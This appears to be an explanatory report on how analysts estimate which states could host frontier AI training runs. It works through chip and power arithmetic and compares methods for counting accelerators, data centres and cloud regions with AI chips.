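# Indicators of States' Capacity to Host Frontier AI Training

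## What hosting a frontier training run requires

A state hosts a frontier AI training run when the computers that carry out the run are on its territory. These runs produce the strongest AI models. Each uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and draws as much electricity as a town or city. To assess which countries could host a run now or soon, analysts use indicators that an outsider can count or look up: installed chips, cloud data centres, electricity, capital, skilled people, and political ties to the countries that control the chip supply. Governments use these assessments for export controls and industrial policy. The assessments also matter for proposals for an international agreement to limit frontier AI, because a state that declined to join could host the forbidden training.

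All of these indicators stand in for a physical requirement, and fairly simple arithmetic gives that requirement to within a factor of a few.

### From the size of a run to chips and megawatts

Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. The work consists of additions and multiplications, each called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP in a run is its training compute, which is around 10^26 or 10^27 for the strongest current models (10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros).

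The chips that do this work are accelerators, which specialise in training or running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Accelerators vary widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, bases its conversion on each chip's highest rated speed on 8-bit numbers, but warns that a chip's real usefulness depends on the workload. Totals in H100-equivalents are therefore useful for order-of-magnitude comparisons but are a poor way to rank similar sites.

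Chips that share a training run exchange results constantly, so they normally sit together on fast links. Such a group at one site is an AI cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used a similar definition for its dataset of about 500 systems, including only those that stood on one contiguous campus and reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of their day. The campus condition matters for national statistics because 32,000 accelerators scattered over a hundred machine rooms cannot do the job of 32,000 in one hall. The condition may loosen if power shortages push companies to split runs across several sites, which Pilz and colleagues expect could happen.

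The number of chips that a run needs follows from one formula:

```
chips = FLOP / (operations per chip per second × utilisation × seconds)
```

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that training achieves. It is well below 100%, since chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some fail. A reasonable working assumption is 40%. Colossus, the Tennessee site built by Elon Musk's company xAI, led the world in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it had 200,000 chips and could perform 2.0 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second, which gives a rated speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip.

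Now suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days:

- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.
- One H100 at 40% utilisation delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over the 90 days.
- Dividing 10^26 by 3.1 × 10^21 gives about 32,000 H100s.
- At about 1.4 kW each, the site needs about 45 MW.

The H100 itself draws about half of the 1.4 kW, and the rest goes to the other parts of the server, the network, cooling and losses in the power equipment. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus's demand at 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip, which is close to the 1.4 kW figure. Epoch AI equates one gigawatt with the electricity use of around a million US homes, so 45 MW would supply about 45,000 homes.

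The same arithmetic gives the requirement for other sizes and speeds.

| Size of run (FLOP) | In 90 days | In one year | Time on Colossus as of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 H100s, 4.5 MW | 790 H100s, 1.1 MW | 1.4 days |
| 10^26 | 32,000 H100s, 45 MW | 7,900 H100s, 11 MW | 14 days |
| 10^27 | 320,000 H100s, 450 MW | 79,000 H100s, 110 MW | 145 days |

These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but an error of a factor of ten is unlikely. The 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 43,000 chips at 30% utilisation and 26,000 at 50%. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's rated speed, though some parts of a run need the higher precision. Newer chips do more work per watt. The most flexible assumption is the 90-day duration. Commercial developers hurry because their rivals do, but a government with other motives might be willing to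 wait a year.

### Where the frontier threshold lies

A frontier-scale training run is one as large as those that produced the strongest current models, though people who follow the subject closely disagree about how large that is.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify the models whose developers owe special safety duties, and US export rules adopted the same threshold in 2025. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute behind notable models, which would raise the frontier 16 to 25 times in two years. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about ten times the threshold.

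In December 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published its curve of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. The curve appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese account of the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports his suggestion that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26 FLOP.

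The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's figure covers all of training, including the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. Leaving out that stage therefore cannot explain the low number. But Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in Anthropic's statement leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. His working guesses were 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 1.5 × 10^27 for the larger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027. These are an outsider's guesses, though nothing in Anthropic's statement contradicts them.

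Anthropic may also be unusually efficient. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, in remarks reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders can't check this because competitors keep their totals secret. McCandlish also argued that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for large developers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objects that such a low threshold would impose costs on small developers whose models are far from the frontier. That dispute is about who should have legal duties, not how much compute frontier training needs. On compute, the two sides' numbers are compatible if a very efficient company trains most of its models below 10^26 while the industry's largest runs approach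 or pass 10^27.

A reasonable range for frontier-scale training at the end of 2026 is therefore 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size would require 32,000 to 320,000 H100s and 45 to 450 MW of power. Many more countries could host a run at the bottom of that range than at the top.

A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the record for power capacity in a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt improves by about 40% a year, close to the 34% that Pilz and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025. By late May 2026 the record-holder was Meta's Prometheus site, which Epoch AI put at 760,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size can perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days and 10^27 in under six weeks, so companies evidently want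 such sites for more than one final training run.

### The final run and everything around it

A final training run follows many smaller ones. Researchers first test designs and data on small models, and they use existing models to write synthetic data, which is text for training the new model. Once the model is on sale, answering each user's request also requires accelerators. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

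Companies have only begun to publish how they divide their computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company now reports. How to categorize the work is also debatable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. They would count doubtful cases toward the limit, because a company under a limit has an incentive to relabel its work.

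In June 2026, Epoch AI's site table listed four large sites with Anthropic as the only user: New Carlisle, Colossus 1, Madison and Ridgeland. Together they held about 1.35 million H100-equivalents. By a rough estimate, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 2% of that capacity, and a run of 10^27 FLOP about a quarter. A country with one 45 MW hall could therefore host a run of the size behind most Claude models, but it would still lack nearly all of the computing capacity Anthropic had while it learned to train models with so little compute.

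### Algorithmic progress

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which reduces the chips and power needed in proportion. For example, Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would require 96,000 H100s and 135 MW over 90 days. Nesov also guesses that the methods Anthropic has found since then make training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a second model as good as Fable 5 would need about 10^26 FLOP, or 32,000 H100s and 45 MW over the same period.

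Reinforcement learning can add capability to a base model that has hardly changed. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Someone who judged these models by their pretraining would have seen no progress, though reinforcement learning also requires compute.

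In 2028, a state will therefore probably need far more computing power to match the leading companies than it would need today, but it will need less to match the models of 2026. For an agreement meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, the requirement for matching older models is usually the relevant one, because a model that can help build a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear elsewhere.

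Two things slow the spread of these savings. Leading companies keep many methods secret, so a host state does not automatically get them. Many methods also help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one design saves 10% of effort in a tiny run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A state with small clusters would then gain less than the industry's headline rate of progress suggests.

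### Hosting, owning, operating and developing

The host state has the chips on its soil. The owner, normally a company, holds title to them. The operator keeps the machines running and controls who may use them. The developer designs the model, directs its training and holds the finished weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One country can fill all four roles, but they are often split between countries. By Epoch AI's count, the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and they build abroad as well as at home.

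Epoch AI's site table lists owners and users separately, and the two can differ. At Stargate UAE, in the United Arab Emirates, the owner is the Emirati company G42 and the user is the American company OpenAI. G42 is also listed as a user of the Lake Mariner site in New York State. At Sines in Portugal, the British company Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. Pilz and colleagues observe that a system's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can reach many of these systems from anywhere through the cloud.

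A host state can inspect the data center, tax it, cut its electricity or, at the extreme, seize it. These powers do not give the state the engineers, software and spare parts needed to keep a cluster of 32,000 accelerators running for three months, let alone the knowledge of what to train on it. Most of the indicators analysts use measure a state's capacity to host training, but readers tend to mistake them for measures of its capacity to develop models.

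### Capacity now and capacity within two years

Any count of computing power goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so two years is a natural horizon for assessing potential capacity. The DayOne site at Nusajaya in Malaysia had 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, barely enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. By January 2026 it had 280,000, not far short of the number needed for a 10^27 FLOP run of the same length.

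Planned capacity is weaker evidence than installed chips. In its June 2026 table, Epoch AI listed Sines at 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 and projected 470,000 for September 2027. It listed Stargate UAE at zero in November 2025 and projected 250,000 for December 2026 and 2 million for January 2028. Counting the plan would have placed the Emirates above every site then in operation, although a count of working chips alone would have left them out. Both figures are useful if they are kept separate. If the computing record keeps doubling every seven months, today's record-holder will have about a tenth of the record in two years unless it expands.

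### States outside an agreement

The low estimates are troubling for an agreement that some states might not join. backslashN called Anthropic's figure bad news for proposals that rely on monitoring large clusters. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter in the same thread concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed, since much depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established. Still, the arithmetic gives the worry some support, because a state willing to take a year could complete 10^26 FLOP with 7,900 H100s and 11 MW, as much power as many ordinary factories use.

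Such a state would also have to consider a supply cut-off, in which it could no longer import advanced accelerators or rely on foreign operators. Plans for 2028 would then matter little, because the state would have only the chips already in the country, and only for as long as its own engineers could keep them running.

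## Counting the accelerators installed in a country

Companies own most AI accelerators, and few publish how many they have or where they are. Outsiders estimate a country's stock by collecting public reports of clusters, studying satellite images of the largest sites, working from chip sales, or listing every data centre and deciding which ones are used for AI. Estimates for the same country can differ by a factor of three, mostly because the methods count different things.

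### Clusters in public reports

Pilz and colleagues built their dataset of about 500 systems largely by searching the web. They ran Google queries such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" for each 12-day window from 2019 to early 2025. A language model then extracted cluster names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, which gave about 2,500 candidates. The researchers checked these by hand and added systems from existing lists. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

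In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues), the online version of the data, gives the same split for May 2025.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so these shares are right only if the rest is distributed similarly. Coverage is uneven between companies and chips. The dataset includes 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and about 43% of Meta's H100s but none of Apple's. Nvidia has a reason to publicise its customers' projects, whereas Google deploys its TPUs in-house and gains little from describing them. Governments disclose more than companies do, so the dataset will overstate the share of a country whose computing is mostly public-sector.

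Pilz and colleagues could compare their figures with an outside total only for China, using data from the market research firm IDC. Their dataset covered 10% of IDC's total for 2023 and 20% for 2024. This better coverage explains why China's computing grew 3.5-fold in the dataset over that year but 1.7-fold in IDC's total. China's share of the dataset also rose to about 40% in early 2022 before falling to 15%, and Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether that peak was real. The dataset is therefore more useful for estimating rough shares at one date than for tracking trends.

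China's 15% share also depends on the unit. Measured in 16-bit operations per second, the American systems were 4.8 times as powerful as the Chinese ones. In H100-equivalents they were 7.7 times as powerful (850,000 against 110,000), which would put China's share at about a tenth. The conversion to H100-equivalents gives more weight to chips that run faster on 8-bit numbers, and little such speedup was recorded for the Chinese systems.

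### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI's list of large AI data centres starts from buildings and works back to chips. Its staff find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. They recognise an AI data centre by its large cooling units, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the list then estimates the chips inside in two steps:

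```
IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead
chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
```

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The overheads account for heat from lights and power supplies, and for server components other than accelerators. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using its model, Epoch AI estimates the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit for the site implies.

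The second step requires knowing the type of chip. Where nobody has disclosed it, Epoch AI assumes that the building holds whatever its owner was buying one quarter earlier. Misidentifying cooling equipment can also cause large errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size. It now expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

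By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's list had 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% range of 30–79%. This is far more than the cluster dataset covers. However, most of the sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI deliberately accepts smaller sites in other countries than in the United States. The number of sites listed is therefore not a fair way to compare another country with the United States.

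The table gives the five sites with the most computing, according to Epoch AI, and a large Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.8 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.8 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 |
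| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 0.9 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.8 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |

Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and needs about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same rated computing power. Comparing countries by megawatts would therefore overstate China's computing capacity wherever its data centres use such chips.

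These figures also go out of date within weeks. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW.

### Chip sales

A third method estimates chip sales from the sellers' revenue. Nvidia reports revenue but not quarterly unit sales, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides the revenue among chip models, using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave two totals for sales outside China up to October 2025 that can be compared with the results. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million chips and Huang gave 4 million. For the newer Blackwell generation, the figures are 2.5 million and 3 million. An error of about 15% is small for estimates in this field.

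Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of around 20 million.

The method estimates totals well but provides almost no information about location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves location out of its scope, so a chip that Microsoft owns counts as Microsoft's whether it runs in Iowa or in Portugal. To work out how many chips each state hosts, an analyst needs to know where each company has installed them, which involves all the same problems as finding sites.

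### Inventories of data centres

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, tried to list every data centre in the world and identify those that do AI work. They needed locations to estimate greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on where the electricity comes from. Their inventory has 9,946 data centres.

Few operators disclose what a building is for. Xie and colleagues found direct public evidence of AI use, such as an announcement of AI hardware, for 181 sites. They could not treat the others as sites without AI, because a missing announcement proves nothing. They therefore used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known positive cases and a large pool of unknowns. The classifier looked for features that go with known AI sites, including power capacity, the power drawn by each rack of servers,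 and liquid cooling. Xie and colleagues then turned the patterns into threshold rules and tested each rule on companies that the classifier had not seen:

```
enrichment = share of known AI sites among those the rule selects
             / share of known AI sites in the whole test group
```

An enrichment above one means that the rule finds known AI sites more often than chance would. A rule can meet this standard even if many of the sites it selects do little AI work, so Xie and colleagues call the classifier a screen. They also checked the rules by hand and with placebo tests.

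Each site then gets a weight. Confirmed AI sites have a weight of one. For a borderline site, the researchers disturbed the evidence at random 5,000 times, and the weight is the share of those trials in which the site ended up in the AI group. A country's electricity use follows from the weights:

```
site electricity = 8,760 hours × power × share of plan realised
                   × ramp-up × load factor × PUE
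country electricity = sum of (weight × site electricity)
```

Xie and colleagues apply PUE, the ratio of a building's total power to its IT power, only where the power estimate covers IT equipment alone. For the power term, they prefer a reported figure. If there is none, they estimate power from the number of racks or the floor area, and they use the number of accelerators only when those are missing too. The inventory therefore measures megawatts, and converting it to chips would require further assumptions.

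By this method, the world had 13.8 GW of AI power capacity in 2024, of which the United States had 9.2 GW (67%). If disclosed plans are included, the world would have 48.5 GW in 2030, with 73% in the United States and 5% in China.

A campus that mixes AI with ordinary cloud computing can count in full, because the weight is not the share of a site's electricity that goes to AI. This may explain why Xie and colleagues credit Tennessee with 1.1 GW in 2024, when Colossus, the state's record-holding site, needed only about 300 MW even in March 2025. Either Tennessee had several other very large AI sites that the cluster dataset missed, or the inventory includes capacity that was not running AI chips. The published range for world electricity use in 2024, 54.8 to 59.1 TWh, does not reflect this problem because it excludes errors in identifying AI sites.

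### Why the figures for China and South Korea disagree

China has 15% of the world's AI computing in one source and 5% in two others. Most of the gap disappears once the categories are separate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from early 2026, adds up every kind of chip that Chinese companies can use:

| Source of computing | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
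| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 |
| **Chips inside China** | **1.8 million** |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million |
| **All chips within reach** | **2.8 million** |

The first two rows total about 1.2 million, or 6% of a world total of 20 million. This is close to Epoch AI's share for Chinese owners, as expected, because ChinaTalk took much of its data on these chips from Epoch AI. Adding other Chinese chips and smuggled ones raises the share to 9%, and including rented chips raises it to 14%. The 9% figure is the relevant one for what China could host, because the rented chips are in other states' territory.

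The 90% range for the full total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggled chips never appear in official trade data, and ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single smuggling case. A second ChinaTalk writer also reached roughly 2.8 million by estimating how much computing Chinese models would need. The agreement is encouraging, but the first writer would still be surprised if the number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

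A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. The speech did not specify the precision, an omission that Pilz and colleagues found is common in Chinese sources. The total equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

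China's 5% share in Xie and colleagues' projection for 2030, which amounts to 2.5 GW, is harder to accept. At 1.4 kW each, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates were in China in early 2026 would already have needed about 2.5 GW, and more at Horinger's efficiency. Some of those chips are presumably in small server rooms that no inventory would class as AI sites. Even so, a projection built from public plans will be too low for a country whose companies publish few of them, which is the most likely reason for the 5% figure.

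The sources disagree more sharply about South Korea. Xie and colleagues group it with the United States and China as the core of AI electricity use in 2024. Those three countries used 45.5 TWh, including 38.0 in the United States. The paper's emissions figures suggest that South Korea used around 2 TWh of the remaining 7.5, an average draw of a little over 200 MW. A handful of mixed-use campuses could account for that much electricity without any of them holding a large AI cluster.

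TRG Datacenters' ranking, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, gives South Korea 5.1 million H100-equivalents and 3 GW of power capacity. That is about as much computing as Google owned worldwide at the end of 2025, and would be a third of the world total of 15 million that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026. Xie and colleagues project less than 1.4 GW for South Korea even in 2030, so the ranking must include projects that haven't been built. It also places China seventh, with 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of what ChinaTalk's estimate implies.

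### Disclosure and secrecy

All four methods depend partly on what owners choose to disclose, and owners' incentives differ from country to country. A start-up that rents out chips wants customers to know how many it has. A Chinese operator has reason to keep quiet, because announcements of Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions. Pilz and colleagues also withhold names and round the figures in their published Chinese entries, because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had disappeared or begun distributing malware. This protects their sources but prevents outsiders from checking the entries.

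Satellite images depend least on an owner's cooperation, but analysts can learn much less from them without permits, which show plans and generator capacity. Many governments do not put permits online. A building's design can also unintentionally make its contents hard to identify. For example, Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

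The method is weakest for the sites that a state outside an agreement on frontier AI would be most likely to build. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 45 MW, but Epoch AI usually lists only sites of about 100 MW or more at full size, and it acknowledges that smaller sites are harder to find. A country's absence from the list is good evidence that it has no gigawatt campus, but weak evidence that it has no site capable of a run at the low end of the frontier.

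### Proxies that mislead

The TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that dates from 1993, is a convenient but poor source of national figures. Participation is voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to take a valuable machine out of service to run its benchmark. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022. The benchmark also uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Eagle is only about 27% faster on the benchmark but nearly seven times as fast on 8-bit numbers.

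Counts of data centres are a worse indicator. In Xie and colleagues' inventory, AI sites will make up 4% of data centres in 2030 but 29% of their power capacity, so an average AI site will have about ten times the capacity of an average ordinary one. A country could add hundreds of ordinary data centres without getting any closer to hosting a training run. Counting only AI clusters does not solve the problem. TRG Datacenters credits France with more clusters than South Korea but less than half the computing power. Counts of cloud regions are also easy to collect but raise similar doubts about size.

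Sales by billing address also mislead, because chips may be paid for in one country and used in another. Suppose a cloud company's office in Singapore pays for accelerators, a firm in Taiwan builds them into servers, and the servers go to a data centre in Malaysia. Billing records would place the chips in Singapore, and records of the first delivery would place them in Taiwan. Epoch AI notes that chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to the immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. A vendor's regional revenue can therefore show where companies buy chips without showing where the chips are used.

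### The largest site and the national total

Even a perfectly accurate national total would be a poor guide to training capacity, because the chips in a run normally have to work together at one site. With all 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk places in China, a developer could on paper complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 16 days at 40% utilisation. With the 81,000 at Horinger, the same run would take about a year. Colossus 2 could finish it in 20 days. China may have larger sites than Horinger that outsiders have not documented, but their size cannot be worked out from the national total.

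A smaller country can rank higher on this measure. DayOne's site at Nusajaya in Malaysia had 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, more than three times as many as Horinger had in August. The measure does not cover who would control such a site after a break in supply.

A country can host a frontier run without a record-breaking site. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest final training runs required. A site with a tenth of the record performance could therefore have carried out the final run, though not the experiments that preceded it. Horinger has about 5% of the computing power of Colossus 2, roughly half of what it would need by this measure.

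Outsiders can also observe a country's largest clusters better than its whole stock of accelerators. Pilz and colleagues found a confirmed or plausible cluster for about half of the 25 largest known training runs, although their dataset covers only 10–20% of total capacity. They found no such cluster for the other half, so a country's largest known cluster may not be its largest.

Site figures also need care. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, usually those within 10 km of each other, as one data centre even if no network connects them, and several customers may share the chips. Poor networking is fairly cheap to fix, at 10–20% of a system's cost. Some developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have trained large models across several campuses, so a country with three big sites close together may have more capacity for frontier training than its largest site suggests.

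The national total still sets an upper limit on the size of training run a country can host. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 7,900 H100s for a year, so a country with fewer than that in all its data centres combined could not complete one in that time.

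## Counting cloud regions that offer AI chips

Cloud providers may not disclose how many chips they have, but they must tell customers which chips they can rent and where. Researchers can therefore map these chips worldwide from public web pages, cheaply and without estimates. They count cloud regions, which are named groups of linked data centres in one area from which a provider sells computing. Governments and journalists use the counts as a measure of national AI capacity, although they measure something narrower.

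### How the census works

The method comes from *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024), a census of six large providers: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. It has four steps:

1. List every region that each provider names on its website or in its customer interface.
2. Record which types of AI chip customers can rent in each region. The researchers looked for five Nvidia GPUs: the V100 (launched in 2017), the A100 (2020), the H100 (2023), and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China in response to US export controls.
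3. Match each region to a country and add up the regions.
4. Class each country by the best chip on offer there.

A "Compute North" country has at least one region with A100s or H100s, the chips most relevant to training. A "Compute South" country has GPUs but nothing better than the V100, which may be too slow for training but can still run finished models. The "Compute Desert" is the rest of the world, where none of the six providers rents out GPUs.

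In October 2023, the six providers had 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent GPUs in 101 of those regions, in 30 countries. Seventeen of these countries, including the United States and China, had training-relevant chips, and the other 13 made up the Compute South. The table shows a selection.

| Country | Cloud regions | Regions with GPUs | Best chip | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | A100 | North |
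| United States | 27 | 22 | H100 | North |
| South Korea | 5 | 4 | A100 | North |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | H100 | North |
| Italy | 5 | 1 | A100 | North |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1 | V100 | South |
| Taiwan | 1 | 1 | V100 | South |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 0 | none | Desert |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | none | Desert |

One region is enough to put a country in the top class. Italy qualified with a single region that offered A100s. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, was classed as part of the Compute South.

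Lehdonvirta and colleagues also interviewed ten experts (five researchers, three people from cloud providers and two from policy), both to check the method and to explain the pattern. US export controls explain why no region in China offered H100s, but they cannot explain why most other countries had older chips too. New chips may reach American data centres first and spread from there.

Another explanation is economies of scale. Few customers train large models, so a provider gains by concentrating its best chips in a few places, and developers abroad can usually send their training work to the United States with little loss of performance. When a finished model is running, distance adds delay for users, so providers spread the older chips more evenly. If this explanation is right, a country may lack training chips only because its developers rent them elsewhere, and its class would be weak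 evidence about whether it has the electricity, money or political ties to host a large site.

### The 2025 census and its three questions

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, repeated the exercise with nine providers that hold about 70% of the world market. The three additions were the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The data describe the end of 2024, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald carried in June 2025. The totals in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* can be set beside those of the first census:

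| | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with training-relevant chips | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with chips for running models only | 13 | 9 |
| Regions with AI chips in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips in China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips in the European Union | 11 | 27 |

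The columns don't reliably show growth because the later census covers more providers. China's fall from 27 to 22 is therefore odd, since a wider search should find more regions. South America's count also fell. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s in 2023, but in the later census only Brazil offered any AI chips. Providers may have retired the old chips, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted. Including European companies explains little of Europe's increase, because they ran only six of the 132 regions. The rest reflects real growth or other changes in the count.

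The more important change was in the questions. Hawkins and colleagues divide "compute sovereignty" into three levels:

- **Territory:** how much AI computing is on the country's soil?
- **Provider:** which country's companies own the data centres?
- **Chips:** which country's companies sell the accelerators inside them?

The country where a data centre is located often differs from the home country of the company that runs it or the company that designed its chips. The NZ Herald reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, 63 of them outside the United States, and Chinese companies ran 39, 19 of them outside China. American companies ran 59% of all the AI regions outside the United States. Sixteen of the 19 Chinese-run regions abroad used Nvidia chips, so a government in Southeast Asia might have territorial jurisdiction over a data centre that a Chinese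 company runs on American chips.

ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify as sovereign if sovereignty requires both cloud regions on a country's own territory and a domestic provider. Hawkins and colleagues caution that this partly reflects their choice of large providers, because small local companies can also add to a country's computing capacity. Requiring domestic chips as well would shrink the group further, since most of the accelerators in the census came from Nvidia.

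For a state facing a supply cut-off, who runs the data centres and who supplies the chips matter more than where the data centres are, because seizing one would not give the state the engineers or replacement chips needed to keep it running.

### The OECD's version

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes comparative statistics, wanted national figures that it could update. It adopted the method in October 2025 with *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a working paper whose five authors include all three census authors. The OECD's summary, *The geography of AI compute*, describes the method as reliable, transparent and inexpensive, but notes that it shows which chips are available at each location but not how many.

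The figures in that summary still come from the 2023 census, which the OECD calls a pilot study. Thirteen member countries had computing suitable for both training and running models. Four more (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey in the census data) had computing suitable only for running models. The other members had neither. The summary's figure of 101 regions covers all cloud regions in OECD countries, including those without GPUs. It happens to equal the number of regions worldwide that had GPUs.

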